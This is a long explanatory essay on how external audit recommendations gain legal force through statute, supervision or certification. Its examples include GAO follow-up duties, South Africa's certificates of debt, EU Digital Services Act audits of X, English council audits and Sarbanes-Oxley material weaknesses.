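# How External Audit Recommendations Become Binding Through Statute, Supervision or Certification

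## What an audit recommendation is and what makes one binding

In an external audit, someone independent of an organisation examines it against stated criteria. Accountants audit company accounts, certification firms audit products and factories, public audit offices audit government departments, and a small number of organisations have recently begun to test AI models in a similar way. Most audits end with recommendations, which are changes the auditor thinks the organisation should make. The auditor can rarely order these changes, because that power usually belongs to legislatures, courts and regulators.

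An audit recommendation is binding when ignoring it brings a legal consequence, either directly or through a regulator or certifying body. Auditors generally depend on someone else's authority to make their recommendations binding. Organisations treat some recommendations as if they were law and leave others untouched for years. The auditor's skill and reputation explain part of this difference, but much of the rest depends on what others can do to an organisation that ignores the advice.

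### Opinion, finding and recommendation

Readers often run together the opinion, the findings and the recommendations in an audit report. The opinion is the auditor's overall conclusion, for instance that a set of accounts gives a fair picture. A finding is narrower: something in particular does or does not meet a criterion, and here is the evidence. A recommendation is the action the auditor proposes in response. A good opinion can sit beside bad findings. Knysna, a South African municipality, received a clean opinion on its 2024/25 accounts while the auditors went on making findings about its legal compliance and performance reporting, as Qoyo (2026), in *AGSA warns against reliance on certificates of debt for municipal accountability*, reported. (AGSA is the Auditor-General of South Africa, the national public auditor.)

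A finding usually has four parts. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sets them out in *Additional GAGAS Requirements for Conducting Financial Audits*, a chapter of its rulebook for government auditors. The criterion is the required or desired state. The condition is the state the auditor found. The cause is the reason for the gap between them, and the effect is the harm the gap has done or could do.

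In a hypothetical audit of an electricity distributor, the auditor compares the personnel department's list of former employees with the live accounts on the system that opens and closes circuit breakers. Fourteen former employees can still log in, one of them eleven months after leaving. The criterion is the company's own policy of closing accounts within one working day, and the condition is the fourteen open accounts. The cause is that personnel emails the list once a month to a mailbox that nobody reads. The potential effect is that someone with a grudge uses an old password to cut off a town's electricity. The auditor recommends closing the fourteen accounts and linking the personnel records to the control system, so that an employee's account is disabled automatically when they leave.

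Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, a training text, lists the recommendation separately, after the four elements. Both the text and GAO treat the cause as a possible basis for the recommendation. A distributor that only closes the fourteen accounts has fixed the condition but not the cause, and next year's auditor will probably find another dozen. Whether the finding is closed at that point depends on who has the authority to close it.

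The criterion largely determines how much force a finding can carry. GAO accepts laws, regulations and contracts as criteria, as well as benchmarks and ordinary business practices. If the distributor has broken only its own policy, the board can amend the policy. If it has broken a regulation, the recommendation gains force from a duty that existed before the audit. ProcurementExpress' *2 CFR 200 § 200.339* reproduces a real finding of this type, about a college that could not document its monthly reconciliation of federal student loans. The criterion was a regulation that makes the reconciliation a condition of taking part in the loan programme, and that condition would apply even if the college disregarded its auditor.

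In such a case, the law requires the college to meet the criterion but not to adopt the auditor's preferred remedy, so the college may comply in some other way. The auditor's reading of the law is also not final. GAO's *Conducting the Engagement*, another chapter of the rulebook, leaves courts and other adjudicators to determine whether an act is fraud, and lets auditors refer possible fraud to bodies with jurisdiction. A finding with a legal criterion is therefore strong evidence, but someone with the power to act on it must still do so.

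### Five degrees of force

The weakest position is no duty at all. The organisation reads the recommendation and does as it likes.

At the next level, the organisation must say how it will respond to a recommendation, though it may say that it will do nothing. Under section 720 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code, the head of an agency that receives a GAO recommendation has 180 days from the report to send GAO and several congressional committees a written statement of the action taken or planned. The agency must also send a statement to the appropriations committees with its first budget request made after those 180 days. The section does not require the agency to carry out the recommendation. Congress gave GAO stronger powers to obtain information. Under a neighbouring provision, published by GovInfo, the head of GAO can eventually sue an agency that withholds records.

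Agencies nevertheless do most of what GAO proposes. In GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* the office put the share of past recommendations implemented at 77%, against a target of 80%, and GAO (2026) gave about 84% for the more than 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations it has made since 2010. GAO does this counting itself, and in 2025 it began to allow agencies five years instead of four. The figures also cannot show how many of these changes the agencies would have made anyway. Still, it is a high rate for an office that cannot compel. My best guess at the reason would be

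 that the committees receiving these letters also vote the agencies' money, and that GAO checks on open recommendations at least once a year and publishes their status. Neither is a legal consequence for refusing. Five years is also a long time to leave fourteen strangers with access to a power grid.

An audit recommendation has more force when a regulator can issue an order if it is ignored. The auditor's report goes to the regulator, whose order is binding even though the recommendation is not. The recommendation's force therefore depends on how reliably the regulator acts.

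A recommendation can also become binding through a licence or certificate that the organisation needs. The organisation cannot sell the product or run the plant until it fixes the problem, even though nobody has ordered it to.

The strongest form in law is a direct duty, where a statute requires the organisation to carry out what the auditor recommends and penalises failure. This ordering ranks only legal force, and a duty that nobody enforces can achieve less than a non-binding letter copied to a budget committee.

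### Statute, supervision and certification

The force of an arrangement depends on who decides what the organisation must do, what deadline applies, who confirms closure (the decision that the problem is fixed), and what happens if the organisation fails. Section 720 is weak by these criteria. The agency head decides what to do, the section sets a deadline for the letter but not for the repair, GAO tracks closure, and there is no penalty in the section for failure.

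A statute can create any of the five degrees, because the legislature can set the terms in advance. It can leave the decision to the organisation, a regulator or the auditor, and it can set a deadline or let the auditor set one in the report. Legislatures tend to be clearer about penalties than about how a recommendation is closed. If the statute does not say who confirms that the problem is fixed, the organisation decides for itself when it has finished, and a court may have to settle the matter years later. Company law takes a milder approach by requiring managers to disclose a material weakness, which is a flaw in financial controls that could let a serious error into the accounts.

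Under supervision, a public authority with continuing powers to inspect a firm and give it orders decides whether an audit finding matters. This supervisor sets a deadline and sends its own staff or an outside expert to check the result. If the firm fails to comply, the supervisor can usually impose fines or restrict its business, and ultimately revoke its licence. Supervisors can fit the remedy to the firm, which a legislature cannot do. They can also decide to do nothing, and outsiders may never learn why.

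In certification, a certifier compares a product or process with a standard and decides whether it complies. It records each failure as a nonconformity, the scheme's rules or the certifier set the time for correction, and the certifier checks the correction before it grants or renews the certificate. A firm that fails does not get the certificate, and the consequences depend on who requires it. European law bars manufacturers from selling some products without approval from a notified body, an assessor designated by an EU state. Where only customers ask for the certificate, a firm can choose to lose those customers instead of making the correction.

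### The same recommendation at each degree

The table follows the distributor's fourteen accounts through all five degrees. The deadlines and penalties are invented.

| Degree of force | Who decides | Deadline | Who confirms closure | What follows failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | The company's board | None | Nobody outside the company, unless the auditor returns | Nothing in law |
| Duty to answer | The board, in a written reply | 90 days for the reply, none for the accounts | Nobody; an official checks only that the reply came | A fine for silence, nothing for a refusal with reasons |
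| Trigger for an order | The energy supervisor | 14 days from its order | The supervisor's inspectors | A daily fine for disobeying; nothing if the supervisor issues no order |
| Condition of a certificate | The certifier | 60 days under the scheme's rules | The certifier, after testing the accounts | No certificate, so the company may not run the control system |
| Direct legal duty | The auditor, subject to appeal | 30 days, as stated in the audit report | The auditor, or another body named in the statute | A fine on the company or its chief executive |

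The auditor's wording matters far more under a direct duty, the last row, than in the other rows. A supervisor or certifier enforces its own judgment, and would probably accept a weekly manual check instead of the automatic link if the check worked. Under a direct duty, the company must build the link. An error in the personnel records could then cause the link to lock out the engineer on duty during a storm. The auditor chose that design without ever having run a control room, and has to judge the following year whether it works. A direct duty therefore needs an appeal route, and perhaps a rule that lets the organisation propose an equivalent repair.

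### A public auditor with power to command

South Africa gave its public auditor, the Auditor-General, binding powers in April 2019. Before then, according to the Dullah Omar Institute's *The Auditor-General’s new teeth in action*, the Auditor-General could only report problems and recommend improvements, and municipalities acted on the recommendations largely as they chose. The powers cover a "material irregularity", which roughly means unlawful conduct, fraud, theft or breach of duty that causes or is likely to cause serious loss or harm.

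The accounting officer, the official who answers for the institution's money, first gets a chance to propose a remedy. If the proposal is inadequate, the Auditor-General includes recommendations in the audit report and sets a deadline for them. Section 5A of the *Public Audit Act, 2004 (Act No. 25 of 2004)* then requires the Auditor-General to follow up, and to take "remedial action" if the officer has not carried them out. Where the state has lost money, the remedial action must include a directive to calculate the loss and recover it from the person responsible. If the officer fails to do that, the Auditor-General issues a certificate of debt under section 5B, and the officer owes the money personally. In a municipality, the mayor must collect it.

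The original recommendation is therefore still a trigger, and the direct duty begins with the directive. Unusually, the auditor also acts as the regulator. On paper, the Act answers all four questions well.

The process has been slow in practice. Auditor-General Tsakani Maluleke issued the first certificate of debt, for R4.6 million, in late 2025. She gave the date as October, as quoted in Ndenze (2025), *AG office reaches milestone after first certificate of debt issued*, while the Dullah Omar Institute gives it as 14 November. The certificate went to a municipal manager whose district had overpaid a water-tanker contractor across three financial years. Qoyo reported that it was still the only one in June 2026. Thomas Mamogwe, an official of the audit office, told provincial legislators that when matters reach a certificate "it means the system has failed", because mayors and provincial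 ministers should have acted earlier. The Auditor-General similarly described the powers in AGSA (2023) as a complement to the duties of officials and enforcement bodies.

Some officials surely fix problems at the earlier stages, but others don't, so a single certificate in more than six years is not clearly good news. In Kannaland, another Western Cape municipality, findings from 2023 about a water treatment plant were still unresolved in 2026. At the Department of Defence, the auditors reported no appropriate action on five of seven material irregularities, according to The Citizen's *Defence entities take years to address stagnant R25 billion financial waste*.

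The design causes part of the trouble. Liability attaches to the person, and an officer who leaves before the certificate arrives escapes it. The Dullah Omar Institute reports that some municipalities have rotated managers to avoid liability. Kannaland has had four municipal managers since 2021. Qoyo attributes this to shifting coalitions, but whatever the reason, a successor who inherits the problem needs time to act. The certificate also applies only where there was a financial loss (AGSA, 2026). An irregularity that endangers the public without costing the state money can lead to a binding directive but never to a personal debt, which is a serious gap for anyone hoping to copy the model for safety.

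### Auditors, inspectors, investigators and evaluators

Evidence about what happens to audit recommendations comes from several fields, and findings from one field do not always apply to another.

An external auditor works from criteria fixed in advance and gets access through a contract or a statute. In the private sector, the audited organisation usually pays for the audit. An official inspector works for the state, enters under legal powers, and can often order a repair or ask a colleague to order it. When a firm obeys an inspector, it is hard to tell how much of its response is due to the finding and how much to the inspector's power. Inspection records are therefore a poor guide to what an auditor without that power would achieve.

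Accident investigators start from an event and work back to its causes. They may find that everyone followed the rules but the rules were inadequate. In that case they can identify a cause and an effect but no broken criterion, so their recommendations cannot draw force from an existing legal duty. Their recommendations often go to the regulator itself. Many countries deliberately separate investigation from punishment, on the theory that witnesses talk more freely to someone who cannot fine them.

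An AI evaluator tests a model, or its developer's safeguards, for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. The result is often a measurement, such as how frequently a model completes the steps of a simulated cyberattack, which an auditor would call a condition. It becomes a finding once somebody supplies a criterion. If the only threshold is one the developer set for itself, the developer can change it, much as the distributor's board can amend its policy on old accounts. Evaluators also often depend on the developer's consent for access. They can often show what a model does but not why, so they have less basis for a recommendation than an auditor who has found the unread mailbox.

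## Requiring a reasoned answer to each recommendation

A "comply or explain" rule requires the recipient of a recommendation either to carry it out or to give reasons for not doing so. The approach became well known through British company governance, where a committee chaired by Adrian Cadbury proposed in 1992 that listed companies follow a code of good practice or give reasons for departing from it. Applying this rule to audit recommendations is about the least a statute can do to give them force. It requires slightly more than the letter US agencies must send GAO, which need not justify a refusal.

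The answer is compulsory and the repair is optional, and whether this achieves anything depends heavily on the drafting.

### Choices in drafting the duty

A short deadline produces an answer while the finding is fresh, but within a month a firm can often only promise a repair. The statute therefore needs to require dates for the repair as well as a deadline for the reply. Who answers also matters, because a compliance officer can sign a reply the board has never read, whereas directors who have voted on a refusal cannot easily claim later that they did not know of it.

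Publication lets customers, journalists and the next auditor compare what the firm promised with what happened. It also leads lawyers to write the reply with future litigation in mind. Some findings should stay private until the firm has fixed them, such as the finding that fourteen former employees of the electricity distributor from the previous section can still log in to its circuit breakers.

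The hardest part to draft is the definition of a reason. Suppose the distributor refuses to link its personnel records to the control system. The reply "We consider our existing controls adequate" could answer any recommendation. The reply "An error in the records could lock out the engineer on duty, so a manager now checks the list every Monday" addresses the finding, and an inspector could verify that the checks take place. A statute can encourage the second kind of answer by requiring firms to state which part of the finding they dispute and what they have done instead.

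Someone also has to judge the answer, because otherwise a bad reason for refusing a recommendation would work as well as a good one. But a regulator that can reject the reason and order the repair is already supervising, so anyone drafting a pure comply-or-explain rule has to accept some bad answers. US transport officials must reply to accident investigators' recommendations on similar terms.

### The yearly audit under the Digital Services Act

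Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, sets out the duty in unusual detail. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. There were 25 of them in 2025, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG audits several of these platforms, so it is partly describing its own work. The European Commission supervises the platforms and search engines, and also enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

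At least once a year, each platform must hire an independent auditor to check its compliance with the Act. The Act's duties range from publishing a contact address to assessing whether the service endangers elections or children. Independence rules limit other business between the platform and the auditor. Although the social network X chose FTI Consulting as its auditor, the firm declared in its *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) that its audit team had done no work for X in the previous 12 months and would do none in the following 12, and that its fee did not depend on the result.

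The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", Article 37(4), as quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), requires the report to include "operational recommendations on specific measures to achieve compliance" and a recommended timeframe.

The platform then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report. Article 37(6), as given in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires it to take "due account" of the recommendations and set out the measures to implement them. If it refuses a recommendation, it must justify the refusal and describe any alternative measures it has taken. The audit report and the implementation report both follow official templates, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The implementation report's template has separate boxes for the planned measure, its timing, its result,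 the reasons for a refusal and the alternative. The platform sends both reports to the Commission and publishes them within three months of receiving the audit.

The article does not assign anyone to accept or reject the platform's reasons. The platform decides what to do, and only the next year's auditor must look again. A platform breaks the Act if it adopts no implementation report, but it may well comply with this part of the Act if it adopts a report that gives mostly weak reasons.

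### What two rounds of audits found

Platforms have published two full rounds of reports, in late 2024 and late 2025. The table uses KPMG's counts. Auditors give an opinion on each duty and on the platform overall.

| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| Opinions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Opinions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
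| Opinions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions are not very informative, because one failed duty normally makes the whole opinion negative. The trend in single duties is more useful, but it probably makes the platforms look better than it should. The three shares add up to 100%, so they leave out every duty on which the auditor declined to conclude, and the Commission was investigating many of those. Four services were also in their first year.

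Some of the improvement looks real. In the first round, between 13% and 25% of opinions on the duties to explain recommendation algorithms and offer an alternative without profiling were negative, and KPMG found no negative opinions on these duties in the second. But over the same year, negative opinions on the duty to notify people of decisions on content they had reported rose from 15% to 43%. KPMG also found limited evidence that corrections to content moderation last.

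The recommendations were often undemanding. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed how all nineteen first-round audit reports covered the duties to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as harm to public health or fundamental rights, and found most recommendations on these duties vague and procedural. For example, the Act requires a fresh risk assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a critical impact. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to carry one out, but none of them said that a particular feature should have had one. A platform can accept such a recommendation by writing a policy document, so a high acceptance rate would be weak evidence that users are any safer. EPD's *The Digital Services Act*, written with the Civil Liberties Union for Europe,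 compared the platforms' own risk reports across the two rounds and found no meaningful change in how they described and addressed threats to elections and public debate.

### One recommendation and its answer

X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) answers FTI's audit in 37 entries. X refused outright in 12 of them, in five cases because it preferred to await a Commission decision. In 11 of these refusals, the box for alternative measures reads "Not applicable", and in the twelfth X said only that it was willing to adapt later. In most of the other entries, X reported a change or promised one.

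Some of the refusals are reasonable. FTI recommended that X notify advertisers by email, as well as in its advertising tool, whenever it restricted their ads. X replied that the Act requires an electronic notice but not an email, and that advertisers have to open the tool frequently anyway. A regulator could test both claims. In other entries X cited the auditor's grade, treating "positive with comments", the middle grade, as a positive finding that made change unnecessary. A platform can thus use the middle grade to justify disregarding the comments.

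The entry on the advertising repository is worse. The Act requires large platforms to keep a public, searchable database of the ads they have shown. FTI found that users of X's database could search only one EU country at a time, and that the alternative, a single download file, was becoming impractically large because X never deleted anything. FTI recommended letting users search several countries at once and use wildcards (symbols that stand for any text), and limiting how long X kept the data. X answered that the Commission was investigating its compliance with this article of the Act, that the auditor's findings might conflict with the eventual decision, and that it would wait. It gave the same answer, word for word, to three other sets of recommendations.

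This is a poor reason, because waiting makes sense when a change is hard to reverse or might turn out to be unlawful, and neither is true of letting people search France and Germany together. The Commission had told X in July 2024, before FTI finished, that in its preliminary view the repository broke the Act, so there was little risk that the final decision would demand a less searchable database. X had a decent argument against the third proposal, since deleting old ads would shrink the file at the expense of anyone studying past campaigns, but X didn't use it.

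FTI's judgment also looks poor, because it graded this duty "positive with comments" and the repository was later one of the grounds for a large fine.

### From a refusal to an order

An unresolved finding does not automatically become an order, because the Commission must itself establish an infringement in a formal non-compliance decision. It can then impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Grant Thornton's *Digital Services Act (DSA) Article 37 Independent Audit*, a page advertising the firm's audits.

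Article 75 adds a second stage for breaches of the special duties on the largest platforms. The platform must draw up an action plan that includes an independent audit of its fixes. A board of national regulators gives an opinion on the plan within a month. The Commission then decides whether the plan is good enough and sets a deadline for carrying it out. If the platform misses the deadline, the Commission can impose penalties that accumulate until it complies.

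X has been through most of this process. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million over the repository, its obstruction of researchers seeking public data, and its misleading blue checkmarks. This was the first non-compliance decision under the Act (Chan, *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros*). X had 90 working days to submit an action plan on the repository and data access (SCL, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026, and X has six months to deliver its commitments. These include new search filters, faster responses, and results shown on the page instead of in downloadable spreadsheets (Pala, 2026, *EU Commission accepts X action plan to address bloc's digital rules breaches*). They overlap considerably with what FTI had complained about 23 months earlier.

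X must implement in full any recommendations from its next audit, according to the Commission's statement as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. Pala writes, less strictly, that X must "follow up on" them. On the stricter reading, the recommendations are now binding, because X can no longer reject one and explain why. The board of regulators had found the plan insufficient, and the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points. The Irish Examiner's *Irish arm of Elon Musk's X records loss of €240.5m* reported that X's Irish company intends to challenge the fine in court.

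### Changing the auditor

For its second yearly audit, X replaced FTI, a consulting firm, with BDO, a large accounting firm. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry body that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group advises that auditors should often give no conclusion on a duty the Commission is already investigating, because the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. In the first round, four platforms received no opinion on their systemic-risk duties for this reason. FTI, which was outside the group, did give one. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if a later decision contradicts them.

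BDO followed the guidance. In its second implementation report, X (2025) records that the auditor gave no opinion on ten provisions under investigation, including those on the repository and on systemic risk. X also responds to ten entries graded "positive with comments", all for duties that no event had triggered during the year. None of these entries came with a recommendation, so X wrote "Not applicable" for each.

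The duty to explain had worked to the extent that it made X's refusals public, but a year later it produced nothing on the same subjects. No rule stopped X from changing auditors, and it may have had ordinary commercial reasons for its choice, but the incentive to switch is clear. A drafter could reduce that incentive by letting someone other than the platform appoint the auditor. The Commission could also rule out auditors' blanket refusals to reach a conclusion, whose legal basis Daniel Holznagel, a commentator cited by Albert, considers doubtful. By December 2025, the Commission had not formally addressed the question.

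### Statutory recommendations to English councils

English local government has an older, simpler version of the duty. Under section 24 and Schedule 7 of the Local Audit and Accountability Act 2014, a council's external auditor can make a written recommendation that the council must formally consider. Auditors make many ordinary recommendations without using this power, so using it serves as a warning. The auditor sends a copy of the recommendation to the Secretary of State, the minister responsible for local government.

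The council must consider the recommendation at a meeting within one month, unless the auditor allows more time. It must decide there whether to accept the recommendation and what, if anything, to do about it. It then notifies the auditor and publishes a notice summarising its decisions.

The Act does not require the council to give reasons, so it is weaker on paper than Article 37, but it is stronger in other respects. Elected members must consider the recommendation at a meeting, so they cannot leave the reply to an official. The auditor must approve the published summary, which makes it difficult for a council to play down a refusal. A national body, Public Sector Audit Appointments, has chosen the auditors for most councils, so those councils cannot simply replace an auditor they dislike.

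The government intervened in Slough, a town west of London, about seven months after the council's auditor made statutory recommendations. The recommendations, which Grant Thornton made in May 2021, concerned the council's low reserves and the poor state of its accounts. In early July the council's finance director issued a section 114 notice, a formal warning that spending would exceed the money available. Ministers had by then commissioned an outside review, which reported in October. In December they sent in commissioners with power to take over some of the council's functions.

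The Secretary of State's power to intervene came from a different statute, the Local Government Act 1999, which allows directions to a council that is failing in its duty to secure value for money. The auditor's recommendation could not trigger that power, much as an Article 37 report cannot trigger a fine. It is hard to say how much the recommendation contributed to the intervention in Slough, because the finance director's notice was far more alarming and would probably have brought ministers in by itself.

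### Paperwork, or a case for the regulator

Critics of reply duties argue that they mostly produce documents. They can point to many examples under the DSA, including recommendations to write policies, a stock paragraph pasted under four findings, and a second report with no content. A platform's staff can spend weeks filling in the template without changing anything a user would notice. Worse, legislators may see the completed reports and assume that somebody is checking.

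The usual reply is that a written refusal gives the regulator evidence against the platform, and the legal argument for this is sound. Under the DSA, the Commission can fine a platform only for an intentional or negligent infringement, and the size of the fine depends partly on how long the infringement lasted. A platform that received a specific warning from its own auditor and refused in writing to act on it will struggle to plead ignorance. The date of the refusal can also help show how long the platform knowingly continued the infringement.

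X is the best available test, and the record of refusal seems to have mattered little there. The Commission opened its proceedings in December 2023, eight months before FTI delivered its report, so the refusals did not start the case. The decision also draws on the Commission's own work. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes this work, which includes a calculation that X's human reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application for verified status. The refusals may have made officials more determined, but the Commission could probably have won the case without them.

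A recorded refusal should be more useful where the regulator has not yet noticed the problem, but only if somebody there reads the reports and acts on them. By KPMG's count, the Commission had sent 58 formal requests for information under the Act and opened 15 investigations, of which it had concluded three. At that pace, most refusals will go unanswered for a long time, and may go unread. One inexpensive remedy would be to give the regulator a deadline too. Within, say, six months of each refusal, it would have to accept the reasons in writing, ask for better ones, or open a case. X would then have learned by March 2025 whether waiting for the Commission's decision was an acceptable reason for refusing.

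## Attaching legal consequences to findings in company accounts

United States securities law attaches consequences to an auditor's findings about a listed company, though the company can reject the auditor's recommendations without publishing a reason. If an auditor required to examine the company's financial controls finds a serious enough flaw in them, the auditor must tell investors, even if the company promises to fix it.

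### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Most of these rules come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Congress passed it after accounting frauds brought down Enron, an energy trader, and WorldCom, a telephone company. Arthur Andersen had approved the accounts of both. The Act largely ended the profession's self-regulation by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes the auditing standards for listed companies and inspects and disciplines the firms that audit them. Congress wanted the board to prevent another such scandal, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*.

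The Act also tried to loosen management's hold on the auditor, through rules that are now in section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act. The company still pays for its audit, but an audit committee of independent directors, rather than management, hires the auditor, sets its fee and oversees its work. The audit firm may not keep the client's books or design its financial systems, and the partner in charge must step aside after five years. Stock exchanges must refuse to list a company that breaks the audit committee rules and doesn't fix the problem when given the chance.

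Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley covers a company's internal controls over financial reporting, the checks meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. Section 404(a) requires management to assess these controls every year and report the result. Section 404(b) adds an opinion from the company's outside auditor.

### Three grades of control problem

PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for this audit, sorts control problems into three grades. A deficiency exists when a control is missing, badly designed or badly operated, so that staff doing their normal work would not prevent or catch an error in time. A significant deficiency is important enough to merit the attention of those who oversee the company's reporting. A material weakness is more severe and leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error, roughly one large enough to matter to investors, will get into the annual or interim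 accounts. An amended version of the standard takes effect on 15 December 2026 but keeps these grades.

The auditor reports ordinary deficiencies to management in writing and tells the audit committee it has done so. It reports significant deficiencies in writing to the committee itself. It must notify both management and the committee in writing of a material weakness before signing the report on controls, and investors then learn of the weakness from that report.

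Even if every other control is good, an auditor who finds one material weakness must give an adverse opinion, which states that the company's controls are not effective. By definition, effective controls give reasonable assurance that the accounts are reliable, and they cannot do so while a material error remains reasonably possible. The overall opinions under the DSA are also all-or-nothing, but the American opinion is more informative because lesser problems do not affect it.

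A company's accounts can be correct even when the auditor gives an adverse opinion on its controls, because a weak control does not always lead to an error. The auditor must therefore disclose whether the adverse opinion affected the separate opinion on the accounts. If management leaves a material weakness out of its own assessment, the auditor must describe the weakness and report that management omitted it.

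The standard's rules on communication require the auditor to report deficiencies but not to recommend fixes. Auditors often recommend them anyway, typically in a "management letter". The company can ignore that advice, but before each year's opinion, management must state in writing whether it has resolved the deficiencies previously reported to the audit committee, and identify any that remain. If management refuses to provide the required statements, the auditor should withdraw or decline to give an opinion.

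Auditors do not have to search for deficiencies less serious than a material weakness, so a company with no reported deficiencies may still have many.

### How a second control changes the grade

Suppose a retailer's auditor sets materiality at $5 million, so any larger error in the accounts would count as material. The warehouse software sometimes counts returned goods twice, and the auditor considers it reasonably possible that this could overstate the stock by as much as $8 million. Because the possible error exceeds $5 million, the flaw is a material weakness even if the stock figure is correct this year. The auditor advises the retailer to replace the software.

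The finance director thinks new software is too expensive, so staff instead count the stock at the end of every quarter, before the company publishes its accounts, and correct any total difference of more than $3 million between the count and the books. The software is no better, but an error of more than $3 million can no longer reach the published accounts. The auditor now grades the problem as a significant deficiency, or as an ordinary deficiency if it does not merit the audit committee's attention. If there is no other material weakness, the opinion on controls is clean and investors hear nothing about the software.

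AS 2201 calls the stock count a compensating control. The count lowers the finding's grade only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a material error, so a small change in its design can change the grade.

| Second control | Overstatement that could still get through | Grade | Opinion on controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8 million | Material weakness | Adverse |
| Stock count that catches any total difference above $3 million | $3 million | Significant deficiency or deficiency | Clean |
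| The same count with a threshold of $6 million | $6 million | Material weakness | Adverse |
| A manager who checks each single entry above $3 million | Up to $8 million, in several smaller errors | Material weakness | Adverse |
| The $3 million count, plus a separate pricing fault worth up to $3 million that counting cannot reveal | $6 million together | Material weakness, if both errors could reasonably occur together | Adverse |

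The fourth row shows an easy mistake to make. A control that "catches anything above $3 million" would miss three errors of $2 million each, which add up to $6 million. In the last row, neither fault is a material weakness by itself, but the auditor has to consider faults in the same account together.

The opinion describes the controls on the last day of the financial year, and a new control must have been working long enough for the auditor to test it. If the retailer's year ends in December and it starts counting in January, the adverse opinion stands. Management can announce the repair, but the auditor should decline to give an opinion on that announcement. A company that wants the repair confirmed before the next annual audit can pay for a separate examination of that weakness under the PCAOB's *AS 6115*, though the PCAOB's standards do not require it.

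This arrangement avoids a difficulty with the direct legal duty described in the first section, which required the electricity distributor to build whatever its auditor had recommended. The retailer rejected its auditor's advice and still escaped the adverse opinion because it dealt with the risk in another way, and the auditor only had to judge whether the stock count worked.

The drawback is that much depends on the auditor's judgment of size and likelihood. If the auditor had set materiality at $9 million, the software fault would never have been reported to investors. The auditor must use the same approach to materiality for the controls as for the accounts, which limits how lenient the auditor can be, but "reasonable possibility" is not defined by a fixed percentage.

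### Companies that disclosed weaknesses for years

An adverse opinion puts pressure on a company mainly through the investors, lenders and regulators who read it. The opinion does not itself carry a fine or force the company to close. Moss Adams' *Understanding and Remediating Material Weaknesses in Public Companies* (2025) lists lost investor confidence, falls in the share price, more regulatory scrutiny and higher audit fees among the consequences. The list is qualitative, and Moss Adams, as an accounting firm, has some interest in companies taking material weaknesses seriously. These consequences are plausible, but they are clearly not enough to make every company act.

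In January 2019 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with four companies that had disclosed material weaknesses for seven to ten years in a row. The table uses details the SEC (2019) published.

| Company | Annual reports disclosing material weaknesses | Repair | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grupo Simec | 10 (2008–2017) | Unfinished at the settlement | $200,000 |
| Lifeway Foods | 9 (2007–2015) | End of 2017 | $100,000 |
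| CytoDyn | 9 (2008–2016) | May 2017 | $35,000 |
| Digital Turbine | 7 (2011–2017) | March 2018 | $100,000 |

CytoDyn had used nearly the same wording for nine years in a row. Lifeway had announced three corrections of earlier accounts since 2012, so its weaknesses were more than a technicality. Grupo Simec's management had twice failed to complete the yearly assessment, and the settlement required the company to hire an independent consultant to ensure the repairs were completed. None of the four companies admitted or denied the SEC's findings.

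Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Announces Enforcement Cases on Public Company Internal Controls* (2019) pointed out that the SEC charged none of the companies with making a false or inaccurate statement. The SEC relied instead on listed companies' duty to maintain adequate accounting controls, a requirement older than Sarbanes-Oxley. Melissa Hodgman, an SEC enforcement official, said, "Disclosure of material weaknesses is not enough without meaningful remediation."

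These four cases show that a company can keep reporting weaknesses for a decade and survive, but they cannot show how often companies repair them, because the SEC picked the cases for their severity. Grupo Simec made no significant progress until the SEC's staff contacted it, and it still had weaknesses to repair when it settled. The other three companies took months or years to finish their repairs after the SEC contacted them. At least one of the four seems to have responded more to a regulator with enforcement powers than to its own investors.

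The penalties look too small to explain much. CytoDyn paid less than $4,000 for each year of disclosed weakness, probably less than a part-time bookkeeper would have cost. A company comparing the fine with the price of new controls would have saved money by waiting. The settlements established that a company breaks the law if it leaves a weakness unrepaired for long enough, but they set no deadline for other companies to follow. A drafter copying this system could add one, for example by requiring the regulator to open a case when the same weakness appears in three consecutive annual reports.

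### Who must have the audit of controls

Management's own assessment is compulsory for public companies of every size, but the auditor's opinion is not. The opinion is generally required only if a company's public float (the market value of the shares held by outsiders) is at least $75 million, according to Mondaq's *The SEC’s Proposed Simplification Of Filer Status*. The main exceptions are for recently listed "emerging growth companies" and some companies with low revenue. An exempt company must still disclose any material weakness its managers identify, but no auditor has to give an opinion on whether the managers looked hard enough or graded the problem honestly.

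In May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt many more companies from the audit of controls. According to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*, the audit would be compulsory only for companies that have had a float of at least $2 billion for two years in a row and have been reporting to the SEC for at least five years. A company could therefore go public at a valuation of hundreds of billions of dollars and have no outside opinion on its controls for five years.

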